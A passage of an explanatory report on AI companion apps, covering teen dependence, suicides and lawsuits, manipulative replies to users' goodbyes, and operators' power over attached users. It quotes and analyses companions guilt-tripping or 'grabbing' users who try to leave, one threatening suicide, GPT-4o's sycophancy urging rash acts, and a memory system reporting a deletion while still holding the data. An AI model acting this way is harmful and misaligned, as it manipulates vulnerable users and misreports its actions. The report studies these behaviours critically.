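| Conflict | Frustrated at using it too much, often unable to stop | 18.9% |
| Salience (it dominates the person's life) | Strongly attached to the characters | 13.5% |
| Withdrawal | Upset by changes to the site | 6.9% |
| Relapse | Quit and then returned | 4.7% |
| Mood modification | Uses it to feel better | 4.1% |
| Tolerance | Needs more time to feel satisfied | 1.6% |

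These percentages don't measure how common overreliance is among teenagers, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". They also don't show that tolerance is rare, since someone can need more and more time without mentioning it in a post. Some of the examples fit addiction better than others. A teenager who wants to stop and can't has the central problem of dependence, whereas getting upset when a website changes is common.

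One teenager reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, another skipped classes to use Character.AI, and others gave up drawing, lost sleep or stopped answering friends. More posts described starting to use Character.AI to cope with distress (12.3%) than for creative purposes (3.1%), so the distress often came before the heavy use. Teenagers tended to cut back when they recognised the harm, when their offline lives improved or when the site's restrictions annoyed them.

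*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined a broader sample of 3,930 posts from many Reddit communities, using software to identify posts probably written by teenagers. About 1,550 posts discussed companions as a source of support, and about 1,730 discussed problems such as guilt, trouble with schoolwork or loss of control. Some discussed both. The software prioritized passages about dependence and distress, so the counts don't measure how the typical teenager fares.

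The benefits in these posts could last. One person tried different pronouns with a chatbot and found that it helped them understand their gender. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush how they felt. But someone else had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down, and another felt guilty about pursuing a classmate because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot wasn't real. Reminding users that a companion is artificial may therefore do little to help those who are already attached.

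### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued Character.AI or OpenAI over the death of a relative. In the best-known case against Character.AI, a mother sued for wrongful death after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, states as fact that his chatbot encouraged him to act on suicidal impulses, but this is an allegation, not a court's finding. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits from several families over teenagers' suicides. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the chatbot caused the death.

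The parents of a 16-year-old in California filed the first of the suits against OpenAI, for wrongful death, in August 2025. Seven more followed that November, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website that catalogues corporate incidents and cites the Associated Press. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. In 2026, CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported another suit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

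In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which appears to cover the same death, says the case is one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. Eight US states also sued OpenAI that month. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) found that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight suits are not independent investigations.

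A chat log can show that a chatbot responded terribly to someone in danger, and one such case may be reason enough to fix the product. But individual cases can't show how often chatbots cause deaths. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to divide the number of deaths that wouldn't have happened without a chatbot by the number of people who used one. Lawsuits don't provide a reliable count of those deaths, because they leave out families who never sue and may include deaths that would have happened anyway. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would die by suicide every week even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

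Peart and colleagues report an OpenAI estimate that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations that contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate measures how many people in distress are talking to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed or helped.

Users report both benefits and harms. Peart and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 British adults by the charity Mental Health UK, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these users, 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. The survey doesn't show whether chatbots caused these outcomes, since nobody knows what these people would have thought or done without one.

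Peart and colleagues' own experiment avoids that problem by testing the chatbots instead of their users. With three mental health support workers, they wrote nine scenarios in which someone asks for help with everyday tasks while mentioning five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They either put all five signs in one message or spread them over 21. Four of the models (Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) responded as the support workers wanted in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Two Claude models did better, at 68% to 97% when the signs came together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out. People who confide in a companion every day are likely to reveal distress a little at a time, as in the conversations where the models did worse.

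## How do companion products keep users from leaving?

Companion apps keep users partly through features borrowed from mobile games, such as daily rewards, and partly through emotional messages when someone tries to leave. In an audit of five popular apps, 37% of replies to a goodbye pressed the user to stay. Experiments show that such replies keep people from leaving, though typically for only a minute or so, and that the harsher ones make people want to quit the app altogether. These studies looked at the apps from the outside, so they can't show whether operators intend the pressure.

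Operators have a financial motive to keep users from leaving, whether they rely on subscriptions, in-app currency or advertising. Companions give them an unusual chance to act on it, because users often say goodbye before closing the app, which nobody does with YouTube. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls the goodbye "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app", which an operator that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use.

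### Rewards, levels and notifications

For *Playing Games with My Heart*, researchers used Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025, first as new users and then as subscribers. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. They also tracked the user's "relationship" with a character through levels, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Linky and Paradot also gave users currency for switching on notifications. Linky then sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

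All the apps except Nomi were unclear about how to unsubscribe. When the researchers told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply began "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel "our chats". HiWaifu's character walked away, and Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression.

Many of these features are common in mobile games, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about when an ordinary reward becomes manipulative. They also didn't measure whether the features kept anyone on the apps. One message per app is far too small a sample to show how companions usually respond to someone leaving.

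### What happens when users say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". A goodbye appeared in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from the week-long loneliness experiment with Jessie, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and the rate passed 50% among some of the longest. People who talk for longer are therefore more likely to give the app a chance to respond before they leave.

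The team then audited six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges of small talk, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, or 1,200 in total. The paper calls these "real farewells", although no human users took part.

Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, with very high agreement.

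| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie taken that day | 15.5% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 13.4% |
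| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on chatting | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The 37% headline figure covers only the other five apps (374 of 1,000 replies) and would be 31% with Flourish included. It also gives each app equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

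The word "manipulative" covers a wide range of replies here. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" at the end of an evening, and most people would take it as a compliment. Emotional neglect and restraint are harder to defend, and together they appeared in at most 13% of the five apps' replies.

Combining the audit with the goodbye rate gives a rough idea of how often users meet one of these tactics. If people say goodbye in 11.5% of conversations and 37.4% of the replies are manipulative, then 1,000 conversations would produce

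$$1{,}000 \times 0.115 \times 0.374 \approx 43$$

manipulative replies. Someone who had one conversation a day would get about 16 a year. This assumes that users of the five apps say goodbye as often as users of Flourish, the one app in the audit that used no such tactics. It also assumes that the apps respond to real people after long chats as they did to GPT-4o after four exchanges, and that all five are equally popular. With Cleverbot's goodbye rate, the total would be 87. With Flourish's rate, it would be about 16 for Chai alone and 68 for PolyBuzz.

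### Do these replies work?

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye when told to. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive either a neutral reply or one of five tactics. They left out one rare tactic, ignoring the goodbye. A button to end the conversation appeared immediately after the reply, but people could stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for the extra time but didn't tell them beforehand.

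In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a fictional company's companion responded to a goodbye. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The first two columns of figures below come from the live chats, and the last two from this experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
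|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's widely quoted figure, that the tactics increase activity after a goodbye by "up to 14x", refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie had "one more thing" to say. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone answered the neutral reply. In absolute terms, people sent between three and four more messages, averaging about five words each, and stayed 82 seconds longer.

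Some of this is how conversation normally works, since a question or an unfinished thought calls for an answer in a way that "Goodbye and take care" doesn't. A friendly reply that ended with "Same time tomorrow?" might also have drawn a response, and would have been a stricter comparison. Participants also said goodbye because the experimenters told them to, not because they needed to leave.

The researchers asked people how curious, angry and guilty they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and how keen they had been to continue, then tested which feelings accounted for the extra activity. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. For every tactic, anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which fits people sending a quick, angry response. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the extra activity. Because the experiment randomised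 the replies but not the feelings, the evidence that curiosity and anger caused people to stay is weaker than the evidence that the tactics did.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving. Some 43% were polite, including some whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, and one person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less gentle, including one who told "Jessie", a chatbot that claimed to exist only for them, "you're going to stop existing lol".

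In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it didn't require an existing bond. The researchers tested only this tactic, which relies on curiosity, and the results don't show how any of the tactics affect people who have had a companion for a year. Appeals to guilt might well become more effective as a relationship develops.

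### When pressure backfires

All five tactics succeed if the operator measures only the length of each chat, but some could lose it customers over several months. Restraint raised the intention to quit from 46 to 74, and emotional neglect raised it to 70. Both also made people more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. After the first experiment, one participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

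These answers came from people who were asked about an imaginary app and had no companion to lose. Fewer real users may leave, since someone who is fond of a companion has a reason to forgive it.

The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intentions to quit or criticise the app, which makes it the most tempting reply for a company to use. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. That seems to differ slightly from his own data, in which people rated the reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the app.

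Noticing the tactic may still help users resist it. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the same research, curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews work on manipulative design, cites evidence that users who recognise such design still report being influenced by it.

### Leaving someone who seems to need you

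People in long relationships with companions describe pressure that starts well before they say goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat logs in a diary study.

One man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would "stop talking to me altogether" once his life improved, and he ended up asking about its worries. A woman said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him and wouldn't believe her when she swore she did. On another app, a woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more.

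In one case, a possessive character on Character.AI threatened to kill himself when the user tried to break up with him. She knew he wasn't real, but the threat frightened her enough that she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. The idea is older than chatbots. Some websites similarly use a little shame by making customers click "No, I like paying full price" to decline a discount. Some of the chatbot examples fit the definition better than others. The argument that ends at a paywall clearly benefits the operator, whereas the suicide threat seems to have driven a user away.

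The study can't show how common such behaviour is, because it had only sixteen participants and the researchers found some of them through their public posts about their relationships. But the behaviour isn't limited to one company, since the participants used more than a dozen services, including general-purpose assistants.

De Freitas has proposed an explanation for why such appeals might work. Psychologists distinguish between the urge to seek comfort when distressed, which underlies attachment, and the urge to comfort someone else in distress. A companion that claims to be lonely or afraid can set off both urges. If Juno tells Dev that it dreads the hours when he is away, closing the app means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need him. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially susceptible, as may older people who have lost family members or pets.

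People can feel an urge to care for a machine without believing that it is alive. Karpas compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults looked after it even though they knew it wasn't sentient.

The experiments so far give this account little support. Of the five tactics, the plea "I exist solely for you" kept people for the shortest time, and guilt didn't explain why they stayed. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, which is too short for a fair test. De Freitas makes two predictions that would provide a fairer one. Making people more attached to a companion first, for instance through repeated chats, should make its distress more effective at keeping them from leaving. And users who feel responsible for their companion should withdraw more from other people than equally attached users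 who don't feel responsible.

### Do operators intend it?

Some of the pressure to stay is clearly deliberate. Someone had to program Linky's daily rewards, and xAI's prompt for one of Grok's characters included an instruction to keep people engaged. The source of a chatbot's replies to goodbyes is harder to trace, because the model generates a new reply each time. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that these replies could come from developers' prompts, from training a model towards a goal such as engagement, or from unplanned side effects of training.

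Fiction is a plausible source of the side effects, since language models learn from stories and role-play in which lovers beg, sulk and block the door. Some users also want characters like that. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, who are obsessive and possessive, and another user created the Character.AI character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. But user-written characters can't explain all the manipulation, since 31% of replies were manipulative even on Replika, which has no library of such characters.

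Controlling behaviour can appear in companion chatbots even when the model has no instruction to retain users. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play companions, giving each only a description of its character and the conversation so far. Another model played the user and tried to provoke a particular kind of harmful reply. Even the five safest models showed disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity in an average of 9.5% of the conversations that tested for them. Across all 13 kinds of harm, the rate ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. Because the simulated users were trying to provoke harmful replies, these figures don't measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use. They do suggest that an operator's choice of model can greatly affect how often they occur.

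Two of the audit's findings also hint that the goodbyes weren't carefully optimised. Chai's training on engagement should reward replies that discourage users from leaving, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps. (Chai described that training in 2023 and may have changed it before the audit.) Also, fear of missing out was the most effective tactic in the experiments and put nobody off, but it made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies. Emotional neglect, which held people for the shortest time and annoyed them a great deal, made up 21%. A company that had tested its goodbyes for profit would probably have favoured fear of missing out.

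Operators may simply not have thought about goodbyes. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how users experience the loss of a companion, concludes that platforms treat these relationships as indefinite and don't plan for their end. Comparing Flourish with the other apps can't show that manipulation comes from commercial intent, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time of the audit, but it also differs in its purpose and probably in its prompts and training.

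Internal records could largely settle why companions resist goodbyes. A system prompt instructing a companion to delay departures, or a test comparing how long different goodbyes kept users in the chat, would be direct evidence of intent. Without such records, an operator or an auditor with access could send the same goodbyes to the same character several times, removing the system prompt in one run and using the model from before engagement training in another. If the clinging disappeared when the prompt was removed, the prompt would be the cause. If it appeared only after engagement training, the training would be the cause. If it appeared in every run, it most likely came from the fiction and role-play that the model first learned from. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides instructions for scoring the replies. Evaluators look for cliffhangers, loose ends that invite a return visit, and guilt about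 the user's absence, unless the user asked for that kind of companion.

An operator that keeps whichever version of its model retains the most users may end up with clingy replies to goodbyes that nobody wrote or even read. But the audit named the apps in 2025, and Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without pressuring them. Any of the five apps that has left these replies in place since then has done so intentionally, even if it never intended them at first.

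## What power does an operator hold over users who are attached?

An operator can change how a companion behaves towards all its users within about a day, and doesn't have to tell them. Operators have done this several times since 2023, and attached users have responded with grief, anger and organised protest. These episodes show that an operator can take away something its users love, but they are much weaker evidence that it could get those users to buy, vote or behave as it wants.

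### The leverage argument

Leverage, here, is an operator's ability to change what users do by way of their trust in a companion or attachment to it. The argument that operators have a lot of it runs as follows:

1. Many people use AI companions.
2. Some of them are attached to their companions.
3. The operator can change what a companion says to all its users at once, without their seeing the change.
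4. Attached users act on what their companions say.
5. So the operator can change what many people do.

The first four statements are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be false. Surveys support the first under most definitions of a companion. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial supports the second, though nobody knows how many users are attached. The conclusion follows only if enough people are left after each step. For a single prompting, the number who do something they wouldn't otherwise have done is

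$$N \times a \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of people who use one operator's companions, $a$ is the share who are attached and $p$ is the share of those who act on the prompting. Character.AI has had about 20 million monthly users. If 10% were attached and 1% of those acted, the result would be 20,000 people. Both percentages are invented, and 20,000 people scattered over dozens of countries wouldn't decide an election. But the operator could prompt the same users again the next day, at almost no cost.

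The third premise is easier to check than the fourth because it concerns technology and company practice. It combines three claims: a change reaches everyone at once, users don't see the change, and the operator controls what the companion says.

An operator can reach a very large number of users at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a single default personality in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. To correct that personality quickly, the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. Replacing the whole model took about 24 hours.

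Users may have to ask to learn that an operator has switched the model they are talking to. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could pass a message on a "sensitive and emotional" topic to a different model mid-chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Complaints about secretly switching models*, that the screen had still displayed "GPT‑4o" after the switch. Subscribers could not turn the system off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

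OpenAI's reason was decent, as it wanted a more careful model to answer people in distress. But the same mechanism could serve worse purposes, and it took effect when users were confiding in the chatbot. Users caught it by comparing notes, and The Decoder reports that they even identified a model variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Such changes are harder to hide from thousands of users who talk to each other than from one user alone.

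### Conditions, persuasion and selection

Suppose the company that runs Juno, Dev's hypothetical companion, also owns a travel-booking service and wants Dev to use it. The company could make Juno sulk until Dev books a weekend away, or lock Juno's romantic persona until he does. Something similar happened to the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who had to pay to win back her AI boyfriend.

The company could instead use Dev's trust in Juno to persuade him. When he asks where to buy a train ticket to see his sister, Juno recommends the company's service, and he uses it because Juno's advice has usually been good.

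The operator could also influence Dev without Juno saying anything false, by selecting what Juno mentions. When Dev says he has nothing to do on Saturday, Juno might bring up cheap weekends in Lisbon and never suggest calling a friend who lives nearby.

Conditional affection is the easiest of these to notice and the most likely to cause resentment, and it works only on people who would mind losing the companion. Persuasion requires trust, which people can also have in a chatbot they feel nothing for. Selection requires neither attachment nor trust, so it could also affect someone who uses ChatGPT only for recipes. Attachment still makes selection more powerful, because an attached user spends more time with the companion and tells it more about his life. Selection is also the hardest to detect, because Dev could check a false recommendation from Juno but not a suggestion that Juno never made.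 An auditor would have to compare thousands of conversations to find the pattern.

### What users have confided

Some Replika users have told their companion secrets they had never told a human, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). From disclosures like these, the operator, or at least its software, learns what a person wants and fears, and when he is easiest to persuade. Juno's memory records that Dev feels abandoned whenever his sister cancels, so the operator could easily offer him Lisbon only on those evenings. Disclosure also makes leaving harder, since a new companion would know none of it. At worst, whoever holds the records could threaten to reveal them.

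An operator may still hold a user's secrets after the user deletes them. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Companion Piece*, quotes the policy researcher Miranda Bogen, whose team tested the memory settings of AI systems. Sometimes a system reported that it had removed a memory, and only further questioning revealed that it still had the information and was suppressing it. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, notes that Character.AI's terms give the company perpetual rights over what users write, even after they delete their accounts. Adults' chat histories are among the assets in the company's pending sale.

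Zvi worries about systems that use what they know about a user to raise engagement and revenue at the user's expense. He doesn't think it's bad in itself for a system to know a lot about its user. Someone who wants career advice will probably get better advice from a system that knows about his health and his quarrels with his boss. This distinction seems right, and it means that whether a stored fact helps or harms the user can depend on who operates the system.

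### Replika removes erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content on the app. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted for months now answered "let's change the subject". The company hadn't warned users, who didn't know whether the change was permanent. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

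*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. The forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. To rule out a seasonal effect, the study made the same comparison for 2022. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by one point in 2022, a difference of 12 points. A different Replika update, in June 2023, produced no such rise.

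These comparisons leave little doubt that the change upset people, but the evidence that it damaged their mental health is weaker. *Alignment Is Not Enough* repeats the finding that posts related to mental health rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If those percentages apply to the same set of posts, there were about 4 such posts before the change and 63 after it. The later figure is worrying, but the fivefold increase is calculated from only about 4 posts, and people in a crisis are more likely to post.

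De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users how they would feel if various things ceased to exist. On average, users rated how much they would mourn Replika at 64 out of 100, below a pet (75) but above a favourite game character (55) or brand (47). But they expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika, which suggests that grief over a companion is more than annoyance at losing a good product. The researchers recruited participants through Replika's official forums, so they were probably unusually devoted users.

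On 24 March, Replika's parent company, Luka, let users return to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play, but only if they had signed up before 1 February. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes how many users already felt betrayed by both the companion and the company.

### Character.AI's filters

According to Lange, Character.AI gradually tightened its content filters in 2023 and 2024 without notice, and characters that people had talked to for months became evasive or refused subjects they had discussed before. Users often couldn't tell what had happened. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI romance, quotes someone asking "Was the filter reinforced this month?" because a companion that had recently agreed to sex would no longer accept a kiss on the neck. Others recommended rival apps with looser rules.

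Because the company tightened the filters in stages, users did not revolt all at once as Replika's had, and they spent months unsure whether the app or their own character had changed. There were good reasons for many of the restrictions, since many users were children. But an operator with a bad reason for changing companions would also benefit from doing it gradually.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces most of the disputes over GPT-4o.

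| Date | What OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | Released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users | OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April |
| 7 August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 | After protests, OpenAI restored it for paying users |
| September 2025 | Passed some emotional messages to other models | Users protested, and OpenAI explained the system |
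| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Protests grew to their highest level |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it | OpenAI did not bring it back |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, after the April update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI hadn't intended this, and it hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. For a few days, a chatbot in which many people confided was encouraging them to act rashly. Nobody has published a count of how many did, and the fourth premise of the leverage argument requires that count.

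The removal of GPT-4o in August provoked a campaign under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in 402 (27%). Other posts came from people who had built their work around it. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its manner, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent, with up to two reasons counted per post. The protest was therefore partly about attachment and partly an ordinary customer complaint.

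The protest was also small relative to ChatGPT's size, with posts from 6,270 accounts. When it announced the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That share understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 700,000 people.

Supporters of GPT-4o were still campaigning in October 2026, after OpenAI had retired the model. They wanted the company to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes one supporter's proposal, which compares this request to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. He complained that OpenAI considers the model obsolete enough to retire but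 too valuable ever to release.

### Lange's argument

Philosophers who write about AI companions mostly ask what an AI would have to be, or do, to count as a friend. Lange thinks they have skipped a question, which is who controls the relationship. He proposes three conditions that friendships and other two-party relationships normally meet:

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, and not from an outsider's specifications.
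- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide or alter at will how either party behaves in it.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace, rebuild or discontinue either party while the relationship formally goes on.

Lange argues that commitment, trust and reconciliation depend on these conditions, though meeting them isn't enough to make a relationship good. They don't require anyone to be free of outside influence. Upbringing shapes a friend's character, but the character is still hers, and she can resist people who want to change it.

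Juno fails all three. The operator sets its tone and limits, can change them at any time, and can replace the underlying model while keeping the name and chat history. Juno's replies vary randomly, but only within limits the operator sets, so the variation doesn't make it independent. Lange calls the operator's position "unilateral relationship revision power". The operator can change how the companion treats the user, and the user can't hold the operator to account within the relationship. If a friend turns cold, Dev can ask her why and she owes him an answer, but if Juno does, the people who made that decision aren't in the chat for him to ask.

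Lange illustrates this with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian responsible for words that weren't his, and she couldn't reach Cyrano by talking to Christian.

The moral argument has two steps. The first is that someone who deliberately leads others to rely on them takes on obligations about that reliance. Lange imagines a financial firm that scripts its advisers' every gesture so that clients will trust them, and which therefore can't defend itself by saying it never promised anything. The second is that creating a setting that invites expectations it can't meet is a separate wrong, even if the firm gives notice of changes and pays fair compensation. Companion apps invite users to expect commitment, safety in confiding, and someone who will answer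 for hurting them, while the operator keeps a power that makes those expectations unsafe.

Lange therefore considers such designs *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a weighty reason against them that other reasons could outweigh. This holds even if the operator neither intends nor causes harm. If Juno says "I'll always be here", nobody in the conversation has made a commitment. If Dev confides in Juno, the people who control what happens to his secret aren't accountable to him in the conversation. If an update hurts him, nobody in the conversation can apologise. Lange thinks the objection is weaker for general-purpose assistants, which people turn into companions themselves, but that it still applies when the operator foresees and permits such use.

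### Objections to Lange

Lange argues that people form expectations from how a companion treats them, even though they know it is software and the terms of service tell them that a company can change it. He adds that companions are designed to have this effect. He is right that this knowledge doesn't prevent attachment, but it is less clear whether users expect permanence. The ChatGPT users in *Large Language Lovers* who kept anchor words and records of past chats were evidently prepared for trouble. Lange considers such precautions rational, but users who take them rely on the operator less than he assumes.

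Consent doesn't settle the matter either. In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari doubt that people can meaningfully consent to a relationship with an AI when the alternative for many is "nothing at all". Their doubt applies to some users, but many others have friends or a spouse.

Outsiders also have power over some human relationships. Parents hire a nanny, set her duties and can dismiss her, yet people don't generally think her bond with the child is a sham. Lange answers that parents control the nanny's role but can't rewrite her temperament. A closer case is an undercover police officer who starts a romance on orders, while superiors script it and decide when it ends. Most people find that appalling, which supports Lange, although much of their reaction is to the deception.

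Novelists control their characters completely, and readers grieve when a favourite character dies. Lange argues that novels differ from AI companions because they don't build the expectations of a personal relationship through long two-way contact. That argument works for novels but less well for video games, where characters respond to the player over hundreds of hours. The difference between these characters and AI companions seems to be one of degree, and if so, the wrong should also be a matter of degree.

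An operator that can revise a companion can also repair it. OpenAI used the same control to release the flattering update and to withdraw it. Without that control, the chatbot would have kept urging people to act rashly. Lange can accept this, because he objects to combining the power with an invitation to rely on the companion, and because other reasons can outweigh his. But an operator that followed his advice by making its companion less inviting would remove what many users value most. Lange shows that there is a moral objection to the design, but not that it outweighs the benefits.

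Inyoung Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, makes a related case against letting people marry an AI. She calls a relationship that depends on company policy and continued payment "a subscription rather than a bond". Cheong places the company inside the relationship and Lange places it outside, but both hold that the company controls the companion and doesn't owe the user what a partner would.

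Lange's argument and the leverage argument can each apply without the other. If attached users never acted on anything a companion said, the operator would have no leverage, but Lange would still object to the design. An operator could also steer people through a product they aren't attached to, such as a search engine.

### What limits the power

Wu draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that people respond to a declining organisation by complaining, which he called voice, or by leaving, which he called exit. Attached users have done both.

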